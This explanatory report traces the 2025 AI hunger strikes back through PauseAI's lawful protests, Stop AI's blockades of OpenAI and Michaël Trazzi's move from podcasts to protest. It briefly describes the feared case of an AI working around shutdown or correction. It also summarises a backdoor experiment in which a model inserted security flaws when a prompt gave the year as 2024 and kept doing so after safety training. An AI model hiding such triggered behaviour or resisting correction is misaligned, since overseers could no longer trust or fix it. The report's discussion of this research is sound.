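# Background to the 2025 AI hunger strikes: PauseAI, Stop AI and the move to civil disobedience

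## PauseAI's lawful protests and the split over breaking the law, 2023 to 2024

On 1 September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco offices of the AI company Anthropic. Days later the film-maker Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Both were protesting against the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

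The fasts came out of a protest movement that was then little more than two years old and had already split once. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, demonstrates only within the law. Stop AI, which Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded in 2024, holds sit-ins in front of office doors, and its members accept being arrested for them. The two groups fell out over the practical question of whether breaking the law wins people over or puts them off. Research on other movements bears on that question only indirectly.

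### The fear of losing control

The largest AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every task. Engineers train these systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and still understand little of what goes on inside them. If a weak system ends up pursuing something slightly different from what its makers intended, they can switch it off and try again. The protesters fear that a system better than its makers at planning and writing software could work around attempts to switch it off or correct it.

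Experts disagree about how likely this is. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, notes that two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think the technology could lead to human extinction, while the third, Yann LeCun, staunchly disagrees. PauseAI's *FAQ* cites surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome at 14% on average, with a median of 5%. Specialists in AI safety ranged from 2% to 97%. PauseAI concedes that both groups may select themselves, then asks whether anyone would board an aeroplane that its own engineers gave a 14% chance of crashing. (The median would have made a less vivid aeroplane, though hardly a reassuring one.)

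On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It described the companies as racing to build minds that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control". The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the companies did not agree to it quickly. Other AI work could continue. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but the companies continued developing their systems.

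### PauseAI's first protests

Meindertsma put his job on hold and started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that he took the name from the letter, and that the Future of Life Institute is now the group's largest single funder. The letter had called for a six-month pause, but PauseAI called for an open-ended worldwide halt to the most powerful general systems, until people know how to build them safely and under democratic control. Most existing AI would stay legal. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and had worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank, led a separate organisation, PauseAI US.

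PauseAI's list of its protests has fifteen entries between May 2023 and February 2024, two of them marked as not officially its own. The earliest is a demonstration outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May 2023, followed by protests at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May and Microsoft in Brussels on 23 May. However, PauseAI's *About Us* page calls the Brussels protest the group's first public action, while its FAQ says PauseAI announced its first protest, at OpenAI, on 5 May. The FAQ is consistent with the list if PauseAI announced the OpenAI protest before the DeepMind one. The Brussels claim contradicts the list, unless PauseAI regards the London event as the work of local volunteers.

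The protests were small. The London organisers hoped for up to 30 people. In *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, Volpicelli (2023) counted five protesters, one of them with a placard rejecting a 10 percent risk of extinction. In the protesters' press release, PauseAI (2023) argued that governments should hold an international summit because no company would give up its competitive position voluntarily and no country wanted to stop first. Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park that November, though there is no sign that the Brussels protest helped bring it about. PauseAI protested outside, urging the delegates to put safety ahead of economic growth.

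PauseAI held an international day of protest on 21 October 2023, before the Bletchley summit. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, posted the previous evening, listed seven locations in six countries. In *The International PauseAI Protest*, published nine days earlier, Miller, Elmore and joepio (2023) had promised seven countries. Neither figure measures attendance. On 12 February 2024 the group gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. That May it held protests in thirteen countries ahead of a second AI summit, in Seoul, but Gordon counted only 20 or so people at the London one, chanting outside a government department.

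A larger crowd came to DeepMind's London office in June 2025, for what PauseAI calls its biggest protest up to then. More than 100 people had signed up and perhaps 75 turned out. They accused Google of what PauseAI called "broken promises", saying it had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without honouring safety commitments it signed the year before. In August PauseAI's British branch followed up with an open letter that more than 60 UK politicians signed. It emerged that Google had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model before release. A couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI can reasonably cite the timing as evidence of its influence, but nobody has shown that the letter caused the change.

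### How PauseAI thinks protest works, and its rule on the law

PauseAI uses protests to raise public awareness, attract recruits and give volunteers a reason to stay, and does not expect a demonstration to make a company stop. According to its *Theory of Change*, the race between companies and between countries makes a pause in one country unlikely. PauseAI sees two ways round this. A few governments could start a treaty that others then join, as happened with blinding laser weapons and with the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Or a pause could come through the supply chain for AI chips, which depends on three firms: Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them and ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. Both routes require politicians to act. PauseAI thinks the subject is new enough for even a small protest to get good press coverage, and Politico did run an article on a protest by five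 people in Brussels.

Protesters' manner matters a great deal if they aim to persuade. PauseAI's instructions to organisers advise against swear words on placards, since the press often will not print them, and remind volunteers that some people already think they are crazy. Its statement of values asks members to be "extra careful to not look crazy" and to mention their technical backgrounds. Elmore seems to have taken accuracy just as seriously. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform* she describes learning that she had accused OpenAI of breaching its charter when the document was actually its usage policy. She spent hours finding every place she had said it.

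PauseAI's written code of conduct for protesters makes each of them responsible for obeying all local, regional and national laws and for following police instructions, so long as these do not conflict with the protester's rights or safety. It also forbids physical and verbal aggression and asks protesters to avoid anything that could damage the movement's reputation. PauseAI's leaders interpret the code strictly, so volunteers may not chain themselves to doors, barricade gates or trespass, and damage to property counts as violence. The group's general code, which covers its events and online forums, has no clause about obeying the law and refers protesters to the protest code.

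PauseAI's code for protesters is undated, so it is unclear when the rule on obeying the law was introduced. PauseAI (2023) advertised the DeepMind demonstration of May 2023 as a "lawful protest" and asked people to read the code first, but the notice is a web page, and somebody may have added that request later. An early version of PauseAI's protest list, from before the OpenAI demonstration of 12 February 2024, already links to a code of conduct on protesting. So lawfulness was the practice from the first demonstration, and a written code existed by early February 2024 at the latest, but it is unknown whether that version included the clause on obeying the law.

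### The split

Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI. Reichstadter was in his forties and had long experience of civil disobedience, the open and nonviolent breaking of a law for a political end while accepting the legal consequences. In 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Kirchner was in his twenties. He worked with PauseAI for a time, and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that the two organised a protest together in 2024, very likely the February one at OpenAI.

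All accounts agree that the two men and PauseAI fell out over illegal direct action. PauseAI told Transformer that its leaders "did not allow" the two men to carry out such actions, and that Stop AI was founded for that reason. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." The account closest to the founders' own is *Inside the AI resistance* by Morgan (2026), who went hiking with Reichstadter after the hunger strike. Morgan writes that the two men bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI would not permit, and then formed a new group, but does not mention an expulsion. Both accounts could be true, since the men may already have been leaving when Elmore expelled them, but they differ on how much choice the founders had. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI's founding.

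The new group also demanded more than PauseAI did. Stop AI's written proposal asks governments to ban AGI permanently and destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4. The halt PauseAI wants would end once somebody showed how to proceed safely, but Stop AI holds that nobody ever could, because no experiment can prove that a system smarter than people will stay safe forever.

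### The case for breaking the law, and the case against

Much of Stop AI's argument is about time: if AGI might arrive within a year or two, a campaign that gradually wins over the public through small demonstrations will finish too late. Being too cautious does little harm, according to the proposal, because if five years pass without AGI, "then that is fine". On this view, a criminal record is a minor harm compared with acting too late. Polling strengthens the case. In a 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. If most people already agree, the movement's problem is to get them to act, and seeing someone go to jail might do that where another leaflet would not. Martin Luther King made a related argument from Birmingham jail in 1963, when he defended sit-ins as a way to create enough tension to make a community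 negotiate after it had refused.

One of Stop AI's organisers explained the group's strategy in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a post about a sit-in planned for that October. The organiser argued that a small group at the gate could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw attention to the company. Its members would come back after each arrest until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the argument that the law should excuse a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The organiser conceded that ticking a box in a poll is a low commitment and that most Americans probably did not feel strongly yet. The organiser also thought that "AGI in a year" made no sense, which removes much of the urgency, but told those who did believe it to act accordingly.

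PauseAI's first argument for staying within the law is that the treaty it wants requires ministers and legislators to take up the subject, and they can more easily be seen with people who obey the law. Many of its volunteers had never joined a campaign before and would not join one that might get them arrested. PauseAI also argues that, while the topic is fresh, lawful protest already gets the attention that other movements have needed disruption to get. *Go Mobilize*, which looks for lessons in the protests against genetically modified crops, likewise finds that AI protests have had coverage out of proportion to their size, but it argues that they lack political allies.

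Critics outside both groups have doubted whether tactics borrowed from the climate movement suit AI. A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* points out that climate protesters have a scientific consensus behind them and AI protesters do not, so a blockade over extinction would make its participants look like a caricature of doomsayers. When Stop AI's press release for the October sit-in put the probability of extinction above 99%, a commenter similarly objected that readers would check what experts think, find that hardly any hold that view, and dismiss the rest. Another replied that Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, had grown even though its warnings went well beyond the science. That is a fair point about growth, but it leaves open whether such a group can persuade legislators.

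### What research on other movements can say

Stop AI's proposal relies on a 3.5% threshold identified by the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth looked at the data again and noticed that no campaign had failed in which at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. Stop AI plans to reach that share in the United States, about 12 million people, through civil disobedience and ordinary protest.

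Chenoweth has since warned against using the figure this way, in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020). The campaigns in the data were trying to bring down a government or win independence for a territory, so the figure doesn't show what it takes to change a policy. Two movements have passed the mark and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain in 2011, and many have won with fewer people. A crowd that large also tends to reflect much wider support, which organisers cannot create just by getting 3.5% of the population onto the streets. Stop AI tries to make its own campaign comparable to those in the data by calling the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI, which stretches the word a long way. According to the proposal, the statistic is only meant to show the power of peaceful protest.

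The same proposal includes a second plan, in which a small group would repeatedly barricade AI offices and data centres. Stop AI says this could "very easily" stop AGI, but Chenoweth's work does not support that claim. Stop AI cites Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and demanded an end to new oil and gas licences, and says Parliament met the demand in 2024. But the Labour Party had won that year's election on a manifesto that promised no new licences, and it had many reasons for the promise besides the roadblocks.

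A better argument for a small disruptive group is that it could help the moderates. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate one. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), with two online experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group whose tactics or aims varied. When the second group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

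Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same thing outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They used a YouGov panel that questioned 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to about 53%. The rise was small, and without a comparison group, other news could account for some of it, such as the United Nations climate summit that opened at almost the same time.

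Disruptive protest usually reduces support for the group that carries it out. In six experiments that Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published as *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), people gave less support to movements that used more extreme actions, including blocking a highway. An early version of PauseAI's guide for organisers said that protest has no "backfire" effect unless it is violent, and the current version says there is no evidence for such an effect. The experiments provide some evidence that disruption can backfire even when it hurts nobody. PauseAI's mistake weakens the case for its own rule that protests must stay lawful.

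None of these researchers studied groups of a few dozen people working on a subject that most of the public has barely considered. Just Stop Oil was all over the British news that week, whereas someone who has never heard of Stop AI cannot think better of PauseAI by comparison. Friends of the Earth also had a familiar name and decades of goodwill. The studies measured what people said about organisations, not what companies or legislatures did. If any finding carries over, it is probably the contrast effect, but that depends on the public telling PauseAI and Stop AI apart, which their names make hard. In April 2026, after a man whom both groups disowned allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reporters questioned PauseAI as well as Stop AI. Elmore told Goldman that she expected people to learn the difference as they learned more about the subject.

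## Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI and the blockades at OpenAI, 2024 to mid-2025

Reichstadter had already been on a hunger strike three years before the one outside Anthropic. In April 2022 he fasted for 14 days to press Daniella Levine Cava, the mayor of Miami-Dade County in Florida, to declare a climate emergency, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Morgan adds that he did it outside the mayor's offices. The later fast had much the same design but targeted a company's chief executive. Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, reports that Reichstadter mentioned the climate fast when he described how he was coping with the later one.

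On 6 June 2022, two months after the Miami fast, he jumped the barricades outside the Supreme Court in Washington and fastened himself by the neck to the security fence. He was protesting because he expected the court to end the constitutional right to abortion. Cyprus Mail's *Abortion rights protester locks neck to US Supreme Court fence* (2022) describes a heavy bicycle lock, while Euronews' *An abortion rights activist chains himself to the SCOTUS fence* (2022) describes a metal chain. Police cut him loose with bolt cutters after about 15 minutes and arrested him.

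He climbed an arch of the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge on 24 June, the day of the court's ruling. He stayed there for 28 hours, which closed a road that carries up to 77,000 commuters a day. He had no water because his only bottle had rolled off during the climb, and he spent much of the time talking to viewers on a livestream. DCist (2022), a local news site, reported his argument that peacefully bringing a city to a halt gives protesters bargaining power that they don't get from holding a sign for a couple of hours and going home. Some people who agreed with him about abortion complained about the traffic. Before the police took him to jail, he promised to start an organisation for "highly disruptive, outrageous, nonviolent, illegal" action on abortion rights, but the one he helped to start two years later was about AI.

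He told Morgan that he first worried about very powerful AI as a college student, and that the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the worry concrete. Accounts differ on when he moved to California. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, reports that he put a 20-year career in the jewellery business on hold and moved in 2022 to warn people about AI. Morgan says he arrived in 2024, after meeting Sam Kirchner through PauseAI. The later date is much more likely, because in the summer of 2022 he was still living in Miami and campaigning about abortion, and ChatGPT did not appear until that November. He left two teenage children in Miami.

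### A small group with very large demands

Transformer traces Stop AI to an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician who had studied neuroscience, came from Seattle to set up the group. Its April 2025 press release lists two co-founders, and by July there was a third, Derek Allen. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that most members had once shared a house in West Oakland. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years, met the two founders at a protest in support of Palestine and started going to their meetings. She told Morgan that for her the cause was about corporations "running the world".

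In its written proposal, Stop AI asks for a permanent ban on AGI and details how governments should enforce it. They would disband every company devoted to general-purpose AI and track computer chips the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons. A new federal agency would protect Americans from AI, and everyone in it would have to believe that nobody can ever control an AGI. The group also wants to outlaw all AI-generated text, images, audio and video and destroy what already exists. Any profession could vote to keep an AI tool out of its work.

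Stop AI says it would ban "just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive" and wants to leave some room for tools that do one specialised job, but the limit it eventually proposes would outlaw practically every neural network in use, including specialised ones. The first step would be to destroy any neural network trained with more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications), roughly what GPT-4 took. Since better algorithms achieve more with less computing, the limit would then drop to 10^12. The proposal justifies this figure by comparison with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 teraflops, or 80 trillion operations per second. But that is a speed, whereas the limit applies to the total number of operations used in training. A machine as fast as Watson would reach the limit in an eightieth of a second.

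The proposal also contains a promise never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does. According to the same passage, the group would later help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully, and members should be prepared to die doing so.

### The argument for blocking the gate

An organiser explained the October 2024 sit-in by going through the group's own press release almost line by line, often disagreeing with it. According to the release, a few people at the gates would be enough to stop AGI, but the organiser thought stopping it would take many communities working to restrict AI's data, uses and hardware.

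The legal part of the plan was the most ambitious. If a jury accepted the plea of necessity, members might be able to block AI offices and data centres "to our heart's content". The organiser narrowed this to being legally free to keep blocking OpenAI for as long as its harms kept increasing. A reader with some knowledge of the law replied that the authorities would probably just arrest and release them, because that is less trouble than a trial, and that an acquittal in a trial court does not bind other courts. The reader was wrong about the trial, since prosecutors did bring charges, but the second point is hard to dispute. An acquittal covers only what those defendants did on those days, so anyone who blocks the gate afterwards can still be arrested.

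The necessity defence also requires an imminent harm, which was a problem for an organiser who did not believe AGI was a year away. The solution was for the defendants to testify about what OpenAI was already doing, such as training on people's writing and pictures and making it easier to produce disinformation and fakes.

The release cited the 63% of Americans who wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI as evidence that OpenAI and the government were ignoring the public's will. Stop AI's proposal quotes other results from the same pollster in 2023, which found that 82% did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves and 72% wanted development to slow down. Even when reminded that American companies might fall behind China, 67% favoured limits on how powerful models could become. The organiser's doubt about how strongly people held such views seems justified. If the poll was right,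 well over 100 million American adults agreed with the group, but its page for a protest at OpenAI the following January recorded only 18 participants.

The release also said that AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AGI at 14–30%. The organiser explained that the two numbers did not belong together because they came from separate surveys and were different kinds of average, and that the survey behind the 30% was small and probably attracted people who were already worried. The colleague who had chosen the figures thought that researchers understate the danger because they do not want to believe their own profession poses it. The organiser replied that researchers could just as well be overstating it, because they had been telling one another since 1956 that powerful AI was near, and called such guesses a "lousy" way to find anything out.

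The organiser nonetheless defended the release's most extreme figure, a risk of extinction above 99%, with an argument about the very long run. The organiser argued that nobody can test an AGI before it exists or model everything a self-modifying machine will do to the world, and that complex systems eventually fail. The organiser also argued that, through evolution, the hardware and code that best maintain and copy themselves would become more common. Since machines thrive in conditions that would kill people, such as extreme temperatures, they would over time change the environment to suit themselves, whatever goals their makers had given them.

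The chance of a fatal failure depends heavily on the time allowed. If it were 1% a year and never changed, the chance of at least one within 460 years would be 1 − 0.99^460, or about 99%. But if people learned from each fault and the yearly risk kept falling fast enough, the total might never get near 99%. One reader made this objection by pointing out that semiconductor factories have failures all the time, but these do not pile up until everyone in the building is dead, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. The argument therefore requires a reason to think that errors in an AGI could not be corrected. The organiser's reason was that control has fundamental limits, which may be true, but does not by itself show that the remaining errors would be fatal. The press release made matters worse by printing the 99% figure with no time span, a few lines from a warning that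 AGI could arrive that year.

One reader strongly wished the group would drop the number, because even natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say that they agreed with Stop AI except about extinction being certain. Another called the underlying theory crankery and complained that its followers spoke of a "proof" without giving any mathematics. The organiser denied having claimed a mathematical proof, said that the futurist Anders Sandberg was helping to put the idea into mathematical form, and asked critics to name a false premise. The critic answered that anyone who claims a scientific result must first explain it clearly. The organiser did broadly accept the criticism of the press release's style.

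### From the road to the front door

The blockades had already begun by the time of that post. Kirchner and Reichstadter faced charges for three actions, according to a notice Stop AI published before the founders' first trial date. On 12 September 2024 they blocked the road in front of OpenAI's building on Third Street. On 24 September they blocked the entrance to its office on Florida Street, and on 21 October they returned there for the sit-in the organiser had announced. The notice gives no figure for how many others sat with them.

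Over the winter, the group seems to have stopped following its plan to return to the gate after every release. Stop AI invited people to a protest on 10 January 2025, four days after the founders were due in court, saying it did not plan to block roads or doors and would "just plan to hold signs".

Stop AI went back to blocking doors on Saturday 22 February, at OpenAI's Third Street headquarters. Its invitation again called this "a legal protest", but Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that the group also announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors. Presumably most people were meant to stay within the law while a few broke it. The invitation page shows 75 people attending, but *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*, in the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress, puts the number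 at about 35.

Kirchner said through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the company's doors, and invited anyone who agreed to join in. Reichstadter told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat to their lives. He then put a steel chain through the handles of the front doors and padlocked it, and five people took up places at the entrance. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but the protesters refused. A police captain told the student reporter that the charge would be misdemeanour trespass, which carries up to six months in jail or a $1,000 fine. Officers arrested three of the five, one at a time, and cut the chain with bolt cutters. Taken together, the press reports suggest that the three were Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Allen.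 As police led Allen to the van, he told onlookers that they could do exactly what he was doing.

The offer to let the protesters move to the pavement is described in *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, the San Francisco District Attorney's press release about Kaufmyn's later trial. The prosecutors and the group largely agree on what happened, and the defendants freely admitted to KQED that they had prevented OpenAI from doing business. They disagree about what the refusal to move meant. Prosecutors took it as evidence that the police had been fair and the protesters had put public safety at risk, though the press release mentions no injury. The protesters had come to blockade OpenAI and be arrested, and moving to the pavement would have meant giving up both. In a later notice from Stop AI, Kirchner called stopping OpenAI a "legal and moral obligation".

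OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday, as KQED notes, which weakens both sides' accounts. The prosecutors' press release describes interference with a business without mentioning the closure. Kirchner had told the crowd that they would put their bodies on the line to keep OpenAI from building AGI. Chaining the door of a closed office cannot have delayed much research, though it did work as a way to get arrested in front of reporters.

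### The death of Suchir Balaji

The February protest was half about extinction and half about Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had told the *New York Times* in October 2024 that the company broke copyright law in training its models. That November, his parents found him dead in his San Francisco apartment. The medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, and Kirchner said at the protest that the ruling was a couple of days old. OpenAI expressed its condolences and said it had offered to help the police.

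Balaji's parents dispute the ruling and have sued the city and county. His mother, Poornima Ramarao, said at the protest that he had lucrative job offers and was under no stress, that the physical evidence did not fit a suicide, and that the police had not checked every entrance to the building. The parents' private investigator called the examination of the scene inadequate.

Stop AI's own statements about Balaji's death varied. The group wrote in its invitation that he "was recently killed". Kirchner was more careful with the student reporter, saying only that the death was suspicious and needed a full investigation. The group demanded that the FBI investigate and that the government protect whistleblowers at AI companies. While the doors were chained, the crowd chanted that resistance is justified when whistleblowers die. Stop AI could now point to a grieving family and make a complaint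 about OpenAI that didn't depend on any theory of superintelligence. But the group was already under criticism for overstating the risk of extinction, and it was now presenting an unproven killing as a fact.

### Quarrels with other safety advocates

That same month a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at Effective Altruism Global while Neil Buddy Shah was speaking. The conference is for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. The protester called him a "fucking murderer" and crudely suggested that the audience were cowards. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio. The group has also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known campaigners against building AGI. Transformer, which reported these incidents, discloses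 that its main funder also finances much of the work that Stop AI attacks.

Shah is an understandable target for people who think Anthropic is endangering everyone. Bengio and Yudkowsky are odder choices, since both warn of extinction themselves. The likely explanation is in the proposal, which calls AI safety "an illusion". Anyone who believes that no research could make AGI safe will see safety researchers, however worried, as making a lethal project look responsible. The writer Émile Torres, one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters, is a longstanding critic of effective altruism and has called it "sort of a cult".

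The moderates Stop AI shouted at during the conference could already tell the groups apart, and might otherwise have given it money or volunteers. Shouting at them was therefore unlikely to make the contrast clearer, even if contrast is the main way a radical group helps moderate ones.

### Back to the pavement

The group's protests that spring and summer were ordinary. A judge barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises at some point after his arrest, which may be part of the reason. Stop AI (2025) planned a peaceful two-hour protest in front of the Third Street office at the end of the working day on Friday 18 April, under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" It announced another for the same hours on Friday 25 July.

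The group uses its figures a little more carefully in the July press release. Instead of the 14–30% range, Stop AI (2025) cites one survey, in which 2,778 AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 19%. It drops the figure above 99% but still claims that nobody can show an AGI will stay safe forever. The release ends with a promise to protest against OpenAI "until our death".

It lists Reichstadter first among the contacts. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left Stop AI in August amid internal disputes, but Goldman reports a later post in which the group said it had removed both him and Kirchner during 2025. If Morgan has the month right, Reichstadter was no longer a member when he set up his folding chair outside Anthropic on 1 September.

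## Michaël Trazzi's path from interviews to protest, and the choice to fast in 2025

Michaël Trazzi had spent years interviewing AI safety researchers before he began his hunger strike outside DeepMind in September 2025. In February of that year, when Reichstadter chained OpenAI's doors shut, Trazzi was paying seven people to finish a documentary about a failed California bill.

### From research to interviews

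Trazzi comes from Saint-Cloud, near Paris, and was 29 when he fasted. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, a Business Insider essay based on a conversation with him, he says he studied computer science and AI in Paris because he wanted to work on AI safety. He then did safety research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks and closed in 2024. He also worked as a software engineer before moving into media.

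Trazzi was running a podcast, *The Inside View*, by 2022. An inside view is a prediction made by reasoning through the details of a problem, rather than from how similar cases turned out. Trazzi wanted guests to explain their inside views on whether AI might wipe out humanity. The podcast ran to 52 episodes, but Trazzi reported in *Making 52 AI alignment video explainers and podcasts* that 16 supporters gave him only about $100 a month in total.

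The interviews were long and often technical. In February 2024, Trazzi spoke to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic about an experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Safety training failed to remove this behavior, and one kind of training sometimes made it more robust. Trazzi and Hubinger discussed the method and possible explanations for the results, and then talked about pausing AI.

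He also talked to people who disagreed with him. His friend Emil Wallner, whose start-up colours black-and-white photographs, favoured faster progress and was not scared of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. They argued for well over an hour, and at one point swapped roles and discussed what Trazzi would do as chief executive of OpenAI.

Trazzi had interviewed Holly Elmore of PauseAI US that January. They discussed what might motivate the head of an AI company to pause, what specifically protesters should ask of OpenAI, and PauseAI's refusal to use disruption. A year and a half later, Trazzi's own protest centred on a specific request to one chief executive.

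By then his main fear was recursive self-improvement. He told Business Insider that the danger would come from a system that automated AI research and built ever more powerful successors without human oversight, which he thought more likely than not before 2030. He said current models could not directly cause a catastrophe.

### SB 1047 and the documentary

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, the bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power, as well as versions of them that cost more than $10 million to adapt. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect their models against unauthorised access and misuse, and take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass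 casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

Trazzi described the politics of the bill in *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, which he published in May 2025. Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it, although its investor Microsoft did not, and Google wrote letters against it. Anthropic's safety-minded employees wanted to back the bill, but Amazon, a large investor in the company, disliked the bill's requirement to check customers' identities. Trazzi thinks Anthropic took a middle position to please both.

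Much of the opposition concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Trazzi accepts that the bill would have discouraged Meta from releasing such models by increasing its liability. But he says critics were wrong to claim that developers would need a kill switch for copies other people had downloaded.

He also suspected that the opposition was less independent than it looked. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill, and he noticed its talking points in statements by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then members of Congress and finally Nancy Pelosi. The firm was a lead investor in Li's start-up. These links are suggestive at most, since people who read the same bill may well raise the same objections. Trazzi met start-up founders at a party for the veto and found many of them genuinely worried about open source.

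Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

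Trazzi had begun filming that month. In October, *Finishing The SB-1047 Documentary* (Trazzi, 2024) proposed a one-hour film that would present supporters and opponents in a balanced way. The finished film lasts 30 minutes and focuses on the bill's story, so it leaves out several criticisms that Trazzi considered valid. Leonard Tang had told him that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying models. Gabriel Weil thought the bill was too weak and wanted developers to be liable for harm even when they had been careful.

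Trazzi took some care over how he described people's positions. When he sorted long interviews about the bill by the speaker's view, one interviewee, Charles Foster, said he wouldn't call himself a proponent. Trazzi then added a group for people who had changed their minds or ended up in the middle.

Trazzi planned to make the film in six weeks for $55,000, but it took 27 weeks and cost $157,000. He raised about $143,000, of which $20,000 came from the Future of Life Institute and most of the rest from a grant through the funding site Manifund. He showed a rough cut at a conference in November but could use little of that work later. He then lost time looking for an editor and more money, and the Los Angeles wildfires affected the editor he found. The New York Times and Wired showed interest, but the film did not fit their publishing rules.

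Trazzi released the film on YouTube on 5 May 2025. It got about 20,000 views there and 100,000 on X. YouTube viewers watched 2,500 hours in total, an average of seven and a half minutes per view, or a quarter of the film. It cost nearly $8 per YouTube view, which was an expensive way to reach people, though he had also hoped to show it to lawmakers. He later thought he should have arranged distribution first and spent longer explaining AI safety to viewers who had never heard of the bill.

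### Short videos and the turn to protest

That summer Trazzi reached far more people, with much less work, by posting clips on TikTok every day, mostly cut from other people's interviews. In *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok* (2025), he argued that campaigners were making long videos for YouTube and missing younger people who get their information from TikTok. On Manifund's *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel*, he reported 2.6 million views between 10 and 23 August and 2.4 million in the fortnight to 7 September. One clip, of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, accounted for 1.2 million.

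Some potential donors were unimpressed. Trazzi was asking for $2,000 a week, and Marcus Abramovitch replied that students or people in poorer countries could do the work for much less. Trazzi answered that he spent five or six hours a day looking for good clips and that few people understood both AI and short videos. Nathan Metzger supported the general approach but objected that some of the most-watched clips barely touched on safety and that none asked viewers to do anything. His objection is harder to answer, because a view lasting a few seconds may leave no impression. Trazzi argued in *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* that it was unfair to compare his clips with original films.

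The last of those fortnightly figures includes the first days of his hunger strike. Trazzi, who had previously filmed protests, was now taking part in one. In the Business Insider essay, he explained the change by saying that people's actions did not match the gravity of what they said about AI, and that "this hunger strike is about aligning actions with beliefs". He mentions his documentary there only as a stage in his career and does not connect the fast to the veto.

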